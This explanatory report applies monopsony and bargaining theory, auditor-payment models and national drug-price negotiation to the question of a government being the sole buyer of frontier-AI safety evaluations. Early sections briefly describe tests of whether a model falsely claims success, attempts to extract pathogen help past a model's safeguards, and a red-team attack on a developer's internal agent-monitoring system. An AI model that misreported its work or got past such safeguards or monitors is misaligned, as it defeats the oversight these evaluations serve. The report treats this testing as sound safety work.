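# Could a government that buys frontier-AI safety evaluations set standards the way single-payer health systems do?

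## Who buys, who sells and who is meant to change

In a single-payer health system, one public body pays for all or nearly all of a population's health care or medicines. Canada runs such a system through ten provincial and three territorial insurance plans, which buy care from private providers. In the United Kingdom, the state pays for care, owns hospitals and employs their staff. A country can have universal coverage without a single payer. Germany covers its residents through non-governmental social insurers, and the Netherlands and Switzerland use compulsory private insurance, so hospitals there have more than one payer.

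A single-payer health system can do two things that an ordinary customer can't. It can hold out for a lower price, because a drug company that refuses to sell loses most of a country's patients. It can also attach conditions to its money, such as minimum rules on how a hospital treats people. A government might gain similar influence over AI safety if it became the only buyer of the tests and audits that outsiders carry out on the most capable models. No government holds that position today. Much depends on one difference from health care, which is that the government would be paying the companies that test the models but would want to change the conduct of the companies that build them.

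### Frontier models and the checks that outsiders make

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the best available, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The threshold rises as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the best. Developers are the companies that build these models and control access to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

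An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A common test of what a model can do is the "capture the flag" exercise from computer security. The evaluator hides a string of text in a practice network and sees whether the model can break in and retrieve it. To learn what a model tends to do, an evaluator might give it a programming task that has no honest solution and check whether it admits failure or falsely reports success. Tests of what a model can be made to do target its safeguards. For example, if a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen, testers try to get that help using the tricks a malicious user would try.

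Even the simplest of these is open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that a capture-the-flag exercise may measure real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. It adds that the field has no technical standards for capability tests, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors. Someone would have to write those standards before a government could require them in the evaluations it buys.

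An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. It can cover the company as well as the model, including who signs off a release, how the company guards the model's files against theft, and whether staff follow the written safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, did something like this when it reviewed the method, test results and description of safeguards in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

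An evaluator is any organisation outside the developer, public or private, that does either kind of work. METR is one, and so are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All of them need access, meaning the permission, documents and technical means to test a model properly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have reached the model only through an external interface, where the evaluator sends in questions and reads the answers. That reveals little about how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. Anthropic has voluntarily given an evaluator deeper access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

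### One buyer, or one very large buyer

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. Joan Robinson introduced the word in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) as the counterpart of monopoly. A monopsonist can push the price down because sellers have nowhere else to go, just as a monopolist can raise it because buyers have no alternative. Both kinds of power depend on the outside option, which is what a party gets if it walks away from the deal. A drug company facing a single national payer has a poor outside option in that country.

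US Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is an enormous customer but not a single payer. (Canada's single-payer system is also called Medicare.) Private insurers buy from the same hospitals and doctors, so a hospital that dislikes US Medicare's terms can treat privately insured patients instead. The Medicare for All Act, a bill that members of Congress have reintroduced many times since 2003, would create a single national programme.

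The same distinction applies to AI. A government that spent heavily on evaluations while developers still hired their own evaluators would be in US Medicare's position. It might be the dominant buyer, but every evaluator it dealt with could also sell to developers. This report examines a stronger arrangement, a sole public buyer, in which one public body buys all evaluations and audits of frontier models. Even that body would not control all the testing, because developers also test their own models in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that about two thirds of the evaluations developers cite in the documents they publish with their models are internal.

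### Two parties in one deal, three in the other

When a national payer negotiates over a medicine, the two parties are the payer and the drug company. The payer wants to change the company's own conduct, above all the price it charges, and can influence it through the deal itself. If the company won't agree, the payer declines to cover the drug and the company loses the sales. Rules for hospitals work the same way, since the hospital that must put another nurse on the night shift also receives the payment.

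A purchase of evaluations involves three parties: the payer, the evaluator it pays to examine a model, and the developer that built the model and is meant to change. The developer sells nothing in this deal, so the payer has no money to withhold from it. If the payer cancels a contract because the evaluator's work is poor, the evaluator loses income and the developer has one fewer evaluator examining its model. The evaluator also needs access that only the developer can give, and the developer gets nothing in return except what it learns from the tests and any benefit from a good report.

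A closer medical parallel would be a health ministry that bought every laboratory test of new medicines but none of the medicines. It could probably negotiate lower laboratory fees and dictate how the laboratories kept their records. But a manufacturer with a bad result could go on selling unless somebody else had the power to stop it. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration has that power because it decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews since a 1992 law, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These companies still have to satisfy the agency they help fund, because its power comes from the approval decision.

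Philanthropy, payments from developers and some public contracts fund today's evaluators of frontier models. METR runs on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. The arrangement in which a developer chooses and pays its own auditor is called "auditee pays", and it is spreading. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. The British and American government institutes have also tested models before release, because the developers agreed to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case in saying that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely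 on tests that companies ran themselves or on vendors that they selected.

Requiring an audit does not change who buys it. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developers will still choose and hire the auditor. If the government were the only buyer, it would make that choice instead, and evaluators should then have less reason to please the companies they examine. This greater independence would not give the government any leverage over the developers.

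Developers do sell to governments when governments buy AI models for their own offices. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into those purchases. A government that did so would be using its buying power as a customer for models, and it could do this without buying any evaluations.

### Price, method and model safety

"Influence" can mean at least three things here, and a public buyer might well get one of them without the others.

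If a government were evaluators' only customer, it could presumably push their fees down, much as a single health payer does with drug prices, but it might not want to. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and a government worried about safety might prefer to pay more to have more such organisations.

A government that buys evaluations might influence how evaluators work, including which risks they test for, how many staff they assign, what standard they apply and whether they publish. This is the nearest counterpart to a health payer's rules for hospitals, because the evaluator is the seller and the buyer can write its terms into the contract. But the contract binds only the two parties that sign it, and the developer sets the testing window. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with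 a model and often get only days. Neither the government nor the evaluator can extend that time, even if their contract requires thorough testing.

A government that buys evaluations might also influence the safety of the models, which is presumably why it would spend the money, but controlling price and method is not enough to do this. Even a good evaluation only produces a finding, and somebody still has to act on it. One principle of the design proposed by Kalkar and colleagues is that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and that regulators, courts, insurers and purchasers decide what follows from them. Developers also place responsibility for safety outside the evaluation contract. When Anthropic announced a deal for the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded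 evaluation*, 2026).

Evaluations can change what developers do. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK and US institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also describes developers adjusting how they train their models in response to benchmark scores, so whoever chooses the tests has some influence over what developers work on. How much this improves safety is uncertain, because a developer can train for a better score without making the model any safer. And the fixes before release came from developers who had agreed to the testing and chose to act on the results. A developer that receives a damaging report when a competitor is about to release would be harder to influence. A payer that controls only the price and method of evaluations has no way to make that developer act, although a regulator or a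 large customer who reads the same report might.

### Where the evidence can come from

No government has yet been the sole buyer of frontier-model evaluations, so the evidence has to come from partly similar arrangements and from the current AI market.

Economic theory explains why a lone buyer can get its way when the seller has no other worthwhile customer, the buyer can credibly refuse to buy and can specify and check the service, the party meant to change faces consequences, and access does not depend on that party's goodwill. It does not predict how large the effect would be. Studies of national drug purchasing measure a public buyer's bargaining power, but only over prices and in deals between two parties. Evidence on minimum service rules in health care is more relevant to safety, because those rules govern what hospitals do as well as what they charge. But as in drug purchasing,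 the hospitals that are meant to change are also the ones being paid.

There is less evidence from arrangements with three parties. A field experiment on who chooses and pays auditors can isolate the effect of payment better than any historical case can, but only for one regulatory setting. England's local audits show what happened when one body bought almost all the audits in a sector, but the audited organisations were local public bodies, not private firms selling worldwide. In the security testing of computer products, competing private laboratories check commercial technology against public standards. The subject matter is similar to that of AI evaluations, but there is no single buyer. The present market for AI evaluations has the right product and the right parties, but developers still choose and pay for much of the work.

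None of these can substitute for the others. Public buyers have been strongest in health care, where the seller is also the party meant to change. When the two are separate, usually either there has been no sole public buyer or another authority has backed the audits, which makes it hard to tell how much of any change came from the buying.

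## What economic theory says about a buyer without rivals

An economic model can do what no real case can, which is to change the number of buyers and hold everything else still.

### Fewer evaluations at a lower price

In *Monopsony*, a chapter of the book that introduced the word, Robinson (1969) begins with an admitted tautology, that a buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth only what it adds to the total bill. For one buyer among many, that addition is the price, because its purchases are too small to move the market. A lone buyer pushes the price up by buying more, so an extra unit adds more to its bill than the price of that unit.

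Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluation of a frontier model is worth $400,000 to any buyer, and that the cheapest evaluators can do one for a little over $100,000. Each further evaluation needs people who are harder to find, so a buyer that wants q evaluations has to offer 100 + 10q thousand dollars for each. That comes to $200,000 each for ten evaluations and $300,000 each for twenty. Competing buyers will outbid one another as long as the price is below $400,000, so the bidding ends when 100 + 10q = 400, with 30 evaluations sold at $400,000 each.

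If one public body does all the buying and pays every evaluator the same fee, its total bill in thousands of dollars is q × (100 + 10q), or 100q + 10q². Each further evaluation adds about 100 + 20q, which economists call the marginal outlay. It reaches $400,000 at fifteen evaluations, when the fee is $250,000. The buyer stops there because a sixteenth evaluation would add $410,000 to the bill, made up of a $260,000 fee and an extra $10,000 for each of the other fifteen evaluators.

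The buyer saves $150,000 on each evaluation but gets only half as many. A sixteenth evaluation would have cost an evaluator about $260,000 to carry out and was worth $400,000, but nobody buys it. Boal and Ransom (2002), in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, describe the same waste when a dominant employer hires too few people in order to hold wages down. If a government wants safer models, buying evaluations this way would defeat its purpose.

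The model assumes a buyer that wants the largest possible gain for itself, but a public body can have other aims. If it counted evaluators' earnings as a benefit to society and not just as a cost, it would buy all 30 evaluations at $400,000 each and save nothing. It could compromise by guaranteeing a fee of $300,000, which would get it 20 evaluations and leave it $2 million ahead, compared with $2.25 million at a fee of $250,000. It would give up a ninth of its gain and get a third more evaluations. A body with a fixed budget of $6 million and instructions to buy as many evaluations as possible would also buy 20 at $300,000.

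Boal and Ransom point out that a well-placed minimum wage removes the reason an employer without rivals has to hire fewer people, because one more worker then costs only that minimum. A government could similarly commit to publishing a fee and accepting every qualified evaluator at that fee. That commitment would be harder to sustain if a finance ministry judged the purchasing body by how far it had cut the fee.

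### Outside options and the fee

In the textbook account, a sole buyer sets a price that sellers can only accept or refuse. That account suits a market with many interchangeable sellers. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, so a government buyer is more likely to negotiate the fee.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two fully rational people of equal bargaining skill should agree on. He required that no other deal be better for both, that the deal treat them alike if their positions are alike, and that it stay the same if options they would have rejected are removed. The only rule that meets all three requirements is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. When both sides count their gains in money, they make the same profit.

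Suppose an evaluation costs the evaluator $200,000 to carry out and is worth $500,000 to the government, leaving $300,000 to share. If the evaluator has no other client and the two sides split this equally, each gains $150,000 and the fee is $350,000. If the evaluator could use the same staff to earn a $150,000 profit from a developer, it would need $350,000 just to match that offer. Only $150,000 would be left to share, and an equal split would raise the fee to $425,000 for the same work. If the government were the only buyer, the evaluator would lose the developer's offer and the extra $75,000 that came with it.

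Not everyone accepts this use of outside options. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, model bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers. In their main model, an outside option changes the deal only if it beats what the bargainer would get by continuing to negotiate. The developer's $150,000 only equals what the evaluator already makes at a fee of $350,000, so threatening to leave doesn't change the fee. A developer offering a profit of $200,000 would raise the fee to $400,000, just enough to keep the evaluator from leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the two approaches on real bargainers, and the prediction that a weaker outside option doesn't affect the deal did well.

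The right figure for an AI evaluator depends on whether it can work for developers while it negotiates with the government. If it can, the $150,000 is its income during the stand-off, and $425,000 is the better estimate. If it has to end the talks for good to take a developer's work, $350,000 is the better estimate. In both cases, the government loses bargaining power once developers will pay evaluators well.

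American baseball shows how outside options raise pay. Until 1976, a clause in players' contracts tied each player to one team, so teams in the same league did not bid against each other. Rival leagues that ignored the clause appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and salaries rose fast each time. Boal and Ransom report that salaries usually fell by about half when the dominant league bought out or absorbed the rival.

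A sole buyer of evaluations would still have to compete for evaluators with developers, who want the same skills for their own staff. The damage from a low fee might also take time to appear. Boal and Ransom cite an estimate that a hospital cutting wages by one per cent would lose about 1.3 per cent of its nurses immediately but four per cent within three years. A public body that cut evaluators' fees could see little harm in the first budget year and later lose the best evaluators to the developers they had been testing.

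A buyer also needs to be able to refuse a deal. Binmore and colleagues treat a threat as empty unless the party making it would want to carry it out. In their model, the division of the gains depends on how patient each side is. If offers follow one another quickly and delay hurts the government twice as much as it hurts the evaluator, the evaluator gets two thirds of the $300,000 and the fee rises to $400,000. Being the only customer doesn't help the government much if it needs a verdict before a developer's planned release next month. A government with its own testing staff, or a second evaluator ready to start, could refuse more convincingly.

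### One buyer facing one seller

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that powerful sellers tend to give rise to powerful buyers, and vice versa, so that each restrains the other. He called this countervailing power. Large retail chains, for example, can bargain with large manufacturers in a way that a single shopkeeper cannot.

Evaluators facing a sole public buyer might form an association to negotiate for all of them. The two sides would then bargain over the number of evaluations as well as the fee. Under Nash's rule they would agree on 30, because any smaller number would leave them less to share. In the first example, those 30 are worth $12 million to the buyer and cost evaluators $7.5 million to carry out. Splitting the $4.5 million difference equally gives a fee of $325,000 per evaluation.

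| Arrangement | Evaluations | Fee | Buyers' gain | Evaluators' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing buyers | 30 | $400,000 | none | $4.5 million |
| One buyer that sets the fee to suit itself | 15 | $250,000 | $2.25 million | $1.13 million |
| One buyer that guarantees $300,000 | 20 | $300,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| One buyer and one association | 30 | $325,000 | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |

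The public body is exactly as well off bargaining with the association as it was when it dictated the fee, and it gets twice as many evaluations. This result assumes that the two sides bargain equally well and know each other's costs. Real associations also do other things, such as keeping newcomers out.

The government is in a weaker position when only one organisation can test a model for a particular danger. No rival buyer can outbid the government, but it has no other evaluator to turn to, so the fee could settle anywhere between the $200,000 the work costs and the $500,000 it is worth to the government.

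Galbraith's argument is about the party a buyer deals with, which for a buyer of evaluations is the evaluator, not the developer.

### What the contract leaves out

Cheap evaluations are no use if they are careless, and the buyer's power to demand care depends on what it can usefully write into a contract. A contract might require four testers for three weeks, a daily log and a published report. The government can count the testers, read the log and withhold payment if either falls short. It cannot usefully require the testers to try as hard as a determined attacker would, because when a test finds nothing, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the model is safe or the search was half-hearted.

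*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that is the only customer for a service, as it is for prisons, and pays a private contractor a fixed price. The contract is incomplete, meaning it leaves out things that matter because nobody could foresee them all or prove them in court. Within its terms, the contractor can work on cutting costs, which lowers quality, or on improving quality.

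The contractor keeps every dollar it saves, while the government bears the loss of quality. For example, an evaluator might spend $10,000 working out how to replace some of its expert testers with automated scripts. If this saves $50,000 but makes the results worth $45,000 less to the government, the evaluator goes ahead because it gains $40,000, even though the two parties together lose $5,000. The evaluator also has too little incentive to make improvements, because it has to persuade the government to pay extra for them. If a new kind of test would cost $60,000 to develop and be worth $100,000 to the government, an even split of that value would give the evaluator only $50,000, which is less than the development cost, so it doesn't develop the test.

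In the model, the contractor cuts the same corners at any fixed price, because a higher fee adds to profit without making the scripts less tempting. A low fee does harm by affecting who wins the contract and what staff they can afford. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a much lower bid than a competitor's, partly by assuming lower wages. It then hired people who had guarded goods in warehouses, and gave them less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had also failed to enforce the contract's terms, so it left its buying power unused even where the contract was clear.

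The gap can be narrowed where performance is measurable. A buyer can test whether a weapon meets its specified range and accuracy, which is why Hart and colleagues are comfortable with private arms makers. Prison standards show the risk of settling for easier specifications. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards, which tended to require a prison to have a written policy on a subject without saying what the policy should contain. A government could buy many AI audits of this kind and learn mainly whether developers have written policies.

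A government could also do the work in-house, as the UK AI Security Institute does. In the model, a public employee needs permission to cut costs and so does less damage, but has less reason to innovate, because the employer can keep the idea and replace the employee. Hart and colleagues find a clear case for public provision only when cost-cutting does a lot of harm and either innovation matters little or the staff are hard to replace. Careless evaluation of a dangerous AI model could do a lot of harm, but new methods matter too, since each generation of AI models can do things that older tests don't cover. It is therefore unclear from the economic model whether a government should contract out evaluations or employ evaluators, though employing them is the better choice if they would be hard to replace.

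### Paying auditors by results

A government that can't judge the quality of an audit directly might try paying for results. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a government that funds auditors of AI companies but can't tell good auditors from bad. They warn about the most obvious scheme, paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour.

Auditors move first in the model. A good auditor spends 1 unit more on tools and staff than a poor one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how safe to be, and many learn to be careful only when the auditor is good.

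Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. A good auditor deters its companies from acting unsafely, so it catches no one, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent on quality. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and companies go back to acting unsafely. When risks are at a level where society would want companies to be careful but competition pushes them the other way, the bounty changes almost nothing in the long run.

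Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 units and taking the money back from any auditor that let an unsafe company through. A good auditor keeps 0.2 units after the extra cost of good work if the companies it audits behave safely. A poor auditor loses the payment and ends with nothing if those companies behave unsafely. The scheme fails unless the payment is larger than the extra cost of good work. Adding bounties makes the scheme worse, and its benefit collapsed when a fifth of the money went to them.

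Bova et al. argue that bounties for auditors would differ from those that software companies already pay, with apparent success, to outsiders who find security flaws. Software companies offer the bounties themselves and lose little beyond the cost of a repair when someone claims one. An audit that can delay a product gives the company a much stronger reason to adapt its behaviour to the auditor. Bounties would also tempt auditors to exaggerate.

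The government could get around the incomplete contract by taking money back from an auditor if it later establishes that the auditor passed an unsafe system. It would then not need to judge how hard the auditor had searched. But someone has to discover the mistake, so Bova et al. assume that the government monitors AI companies itself. If a danger is rare and very serious, the government could first learn of the mistake when an accident happens.

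They also assume that the government can make companies use an auditor and that a penalty slows unsafe companies to about half the speed of safe ones. Paying the auditor doesn't give a government the power to do either. Even with both powers, the benefit weakened when they cut the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, which is closer to the number at the frontier. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, although the model leaves out competition among auditors.

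### Five conditions for leverage

Three conditions concern the deal between buyer and evaluator. The evaluator must have no other worthwhile customer, or it can hold out for more money and easier terms. The buyer must be able to make a credible threat to refuse the deal, or the evaluator can wait for it to give in. The buyer must also be able to specify and check the service, or it will get a scripted version of the evaluation. If all three conditions hold, a public body controls the fee and much of the method.

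Better evaluations will change what a developer does only if the developer loses something when a flaw is found, and a budget for evaluations does not create that loss. Suppose that fixing a flaw in a model would cost its developer $20 million, mostly through delay. A developer that cares only about money will fix the flaw in advance if the chance that an evaluator finds it, multiplied by what the developer would then lose, is more than $20 million. Suppose also that better evaluations raise that chance from 30 to 60 per cent. If a finding would cost the developer $50 million in blocked or lost sales, its expected loss rises from $15 million to $30 million, and fixing the flaw becomes worthwhile. If a finding would cost it nothing, the expected loss is zero however good the evaluation is.

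A developer can lower p, the chance of discovery, by limiting access. If it allows only a few days of testing from outside, p might be 20 per cent. The expected loss is then $10 million, and limiting access is cheaper than fixing the flaw. The incentive to limit access grows with L. Tougher penalties could therefore lead to less testing if developers remained free to refuse it, so access must not depend on the developer's goodwill. Customers or regulators could weaken the incentive by treating a refusal as seriously as a bad result.

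These last two conditions matter less for a developer that would fix its flaws anyway.

### More evaluators, and who chooses among them

A government seems better off with many evaluators to choose from. If a second evaluator would do equally good work for $300,000, the first can't charge $350,000. The government can also replace a careless evaluator, which Hart and colleagues mention but leave out of their main model. If it pushes fees down too far, evaluators will close or move into other work, and it will lose these advantages.

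A large supply of evaluators also helps developers if they can choose among them. If each evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a model, a single evaluator will pass the model 40 per cent of the time. If the developer can hire five and publish only the most favourable report, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. This assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the developer would gain less from hiring several.

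This matters even if developers are honest. Bova et al. expect that companies allowed to set the price themselves will pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. Evaluators who want the work will then learn to give favourable judgements. But Bova et al. also think a company would find it harder to collude with many auditors than with a single regulator, which is an advantage of a crowded market.

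A sole public buyer keeps the benefit of having many evaluators and removes most of the danger that they will compete to please the developer, provided that it assigns them itself. If it paid for the evaluations but let the developer pick from a list, that competition would continue. Even with assignment, a developer could publish its own results or go to an evaluator in another country. Those reports do little harm if a regulator or a large customer accepts only the verdict that the public body bought. If they count equally, the developer can still use them to get around an unfavorable verdict.

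### The size of the effects

None of these models gives the size of any effect. In the textbook case, the gap between what a unit is worth and what the buyer pays, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage of supply that the buyer loses by paying one per cent less. At 15 evaluations in the example, the elasticity is about 1.67, so the gap between the $400,000 value and the $250,000 price is 60 per cent of the price. These figures depend on an invented supply curve, and a real estimate would require data on how many evaluators leave when fees fall.

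How a market looks is a poor guide to how much power a buyer has over prices. Economists long used the remote mining town, with its single employer, as the standard example of monopsony. In West Virginia in the early 1920s, 79 per cent of coal miners lived in company-owned housing, yet one study cited by Boal and Ransom found that they changed employers readily and that the companies could push wages down by only about 5 per cent. Teachers and nurses are also often given as examples, but estimates of the gap between what they are worth to their employers and what they are paid are close to zero. For baseball players before 1976, that gap was between 100 and 600 per cent of pay.

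The figures in Bova et al. are also assumptions, including the 60 per cent detection rate and the extra cost of being a good auditor. If that extra cost were higher than what the government pays, even their preferred scheme would produce no good auditors.

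## What studies of national drug purchasing show about prices

National drug payers bargain with real companies, so their records show actual prices, whereas the economic models use invented ones. New Zealand's payer works within a fixed budget, and England's compares the cost of each new drug with its health benefits. US Medicare is not a single payer, but it now negotiates prices under a law that penalises companies that refuse. In November 2026 it announced prices that would have cut its net spending on 13 drugs by an estimated 45 per cent.

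### A fixed budget in New Zealand

Pharmac, a government agency set up in 1993, decides which medicines New Zealand's public health system pays for. It must stay within a budget that the government fixes in advance. When a company offers a new cancer drug, Pharmac ranks it against everything else the same money could buy. A company with a patent and no direct rival can therefore still lose out to the maker of an asthma inhaler. The fixed budget also makes Pharmac's refusals believable, because its negotiators have no more money to offer.

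Pharmac uses a reference price for drugs that do much the same job. It groups them and pays the same subsidy for each, normally the price of the cheapest. Suppose three blood-pressure drugs cost $10, $14 and $20 a month. Pharmac pays $10 for any of them, and a patient who wants the $20 drug pays the other $10. Most patients would rather switch, so the maker of the $20 drug has to cut its price or lose most of its sales.

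Once a patent has expired and several companies make the same drug, Pharmac invites bids for sole supply. The winner gets nearly all of New Zealand's publicly funded sales of the drug for a fixed period, often three years, on conditions that can cover quality and reserve stocks as well as price. Losing bidders must wait for the next tender, so each company has a reason to bid close to the lowest price it can accept. Pharmac therefore gets a lower price by promising one company more sales, whereas a lone buyer in the textbook model gets one by buying less.

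Because New Zealand has only about five million people, a company gives up little by selling cheaply there, provided that larger countries don't find out and ask for the same price. Pharmac therefore often accepts a high published price and takes a confidential rebate.

### A price for health in England

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a new medicine is worth its cost to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One QALY equals a year in full health. A company submits its trial results and a price, often with a confidential discount. NICE estimates how many QALYs patients would gain compared with current treatment and how much more the NHS would pay, then divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs.

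According to Cross, Claxton and Hill's *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, until 2026 NICE generally accepted a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, though it could accept more, for cancer drugs for example. Suppose a drug gives patients an extra 0.5 QALYs and costs £20,000 more than the treatment it would replace. That is £40,000 per QALY, so the company would have to cut the extra cost to £15,000 to meet the upper threshold. If it refuses, NICE rejects the drug and the company loses most of its English sales. A drug that adds only 0.2 QALYs could cost at most £6,000 more. The threshold limits the price of each unit of health, so a company can charge more for a better drug.

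NICE assesses one drug at a time, so the NHS could still overspend on many drugs that each pass the test. The voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing, access and growth (VPAG) limits the total by having companies repay a share of their sales when NHS spending on branded medicines grows faster than agreed. In 2025 that share was about 23 per cent. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2024 VPAG operational review* (2026) describes the scheme as a non-contractual agreement with the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the industry's trade body. A company that doesn't join still has to make repayments, but under a separate statutory scheme.

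The NHS may still pay too much for drugs. Cross and colleagues cite a study of the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Those drugs gave patients 3.75 million years of healthy life, but the study estimated that the same money would have bought about five million years if the NHS had spent it on other care. On that estimate, NICE accepted prices that were too high. The five-million figure depends on how much health the NHS gets from its other spending, which economists dispute.

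### Negotiation under a statute

Before 2022, US law barred the government from negotiating prices in Medicare's outpatient drug programme. Private insurers ran the plans, and each bargained for its own members. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to negotiate some prices itself.

CMS starts with the drugs that cost Medicare most and have no cheaper copies on the market. *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028* (McCrear, 2026) explains that a drug made by ordinary chemistry must have been approved for at least seven years, and a biological drug, which companies make in living cells, for at least 11. CMS then sends the company an offer with its reasons, and the company has about a month to make a counteroffer. The two sides can meet up to three times and revise their figures.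 If they still disagree, CMS makes a written final offer, which the company must accept or reject by a deadline.

The law limits the price that CMS and the manufacturer can agree on to the lower of two figures, which are the average price Medicare already pays after rebates and a percentage of the average price the manufacturer gets from buyers outside the federal government. That percentage is 75% for the newest eligible drugs, 65% for those at least 12 years past approval and 40% for those at least 16 years past it. The ceiling therefore takes much off the price of an old drug before negotiation starts.

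A company that refuses to take part owes an excise tax on its sales of the drug. The tax starts at 65 per cent of the combined price and tax, and rises in steps to 95 per cent. At the top rate, the company would owe $19 in tax for every $1 it charged. It can avoid the tax by withdrawing all its products, not just the one under negotiation, from Medicare and from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials call participation voluntary, but drug companies have argued in court that nobody could afford to decline.

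CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* gives the latest results, which are prices for 13 drugs from January 2028. CMS raised its offers during the talks and the companies lowered theirs, which led to agreement on nine prices. For five of those nine, CMS accepted a price the company had proposed. The companies accepted CMS's final offers for the other four drugs. Two more drugs had dropped out because cheaper copies had reached the market, and a court order is keeping Botox off the list while its maker's lawsuit continues.

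CMS estimates that these prices would have saved Medicare $9.2 billion in 2025, or 45 per cent of what it spent on the drugs after rebates. That is a better measure than the cuts for individual drugs, which are calculated from prices before rebates. A month's supply of the diabetes drug Trulicity, for example, falls 84 per cent, from $965 to $150, but the $965 leaves out the rebates that its maker, Eli Lilly, was already paying. The 45 per cent still overstates the saving, because companies also pay Medicare discounts under a separate programme, and those stop once a negotiated price takes effect. Counting the lost discounts reduces the estimated saving to $5.5 billion, or 33 per cent.

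| Prices start | Drugs | Estimated net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | $6 billion (22%) |
| 2027 | 15 | $12 billion (44%) |
| 2028 | 13 | $9.2 billion (45%) |

CMS calculated each saving against Medicare's spending in an earlier year and excluded the separate discounts from the last two headline figures. The drugs differed between rounds, so the doubling after the first round doesn't necessarily mean that CMS negotiated better. There was less left to save where a company already gave private insurers large rebates.

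In the latest round, CMS appears to have used competing drugs as a benchmark, much as Pharmac does. Two breast cancer drugs, Novartis's Kisqali and Eli Lilly's Verzenio, had slightly different prices in 2025, but both will cost $8,650 a month.

### Comparing prices across countries

A country can save money against last year's bill and still pay more than its neighbours. Mulcahy, Schwam and Lovejoy's *International Prescription Drug Price Comparisons* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared US prices in 2022 with those in 33 other well-off countries. It matched drugs by active ingredient and form and took the quantities that Americans used. For each country, it then divided the total cost of those quantities at US prices by their total cost at that country's prices.

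By this measure, US prices were 2.78 times those elsewhere. For brand-name drugs the ratio was 4.22, and it stayed above three after the researchers subtracted estimated rebates from US prices. For unbranded generics, US prices were about a third lower than in the other countries. Competition among the many manufacturers selling these generics in the US probably explains more of the low price than any bargaining power buyers have.

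Secret rebates make these international price comparisons uncertain. Researchers can estimate American rebates from company accounts and government data, but they usually can't see what a company repays to Pharmac or the NHS. If a comparison leaves out large foreign rebates, the true gap between American and foreign prices for brand-name drugs is wider than it suggests. The comparisons also leave out drugs that a country doesn't have, so a payer that refused every expensive drug would look good.

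The countries with lower drug prices include Germany and Switzerland, which have many insurers, so the price gap does not measure the effect of having a single payer.

### Buying power and law

Medicare offers the best clue to how much buying power alone lowers prices. It was an enormous buyer of drugs in both 2021 and 2026, but its size alone had not been enough to produce the 2026 prices. In between, the law changed. It let one agency negotiate for all the plans, put a ceiling on the price and made refusal ruinous for drug makers.

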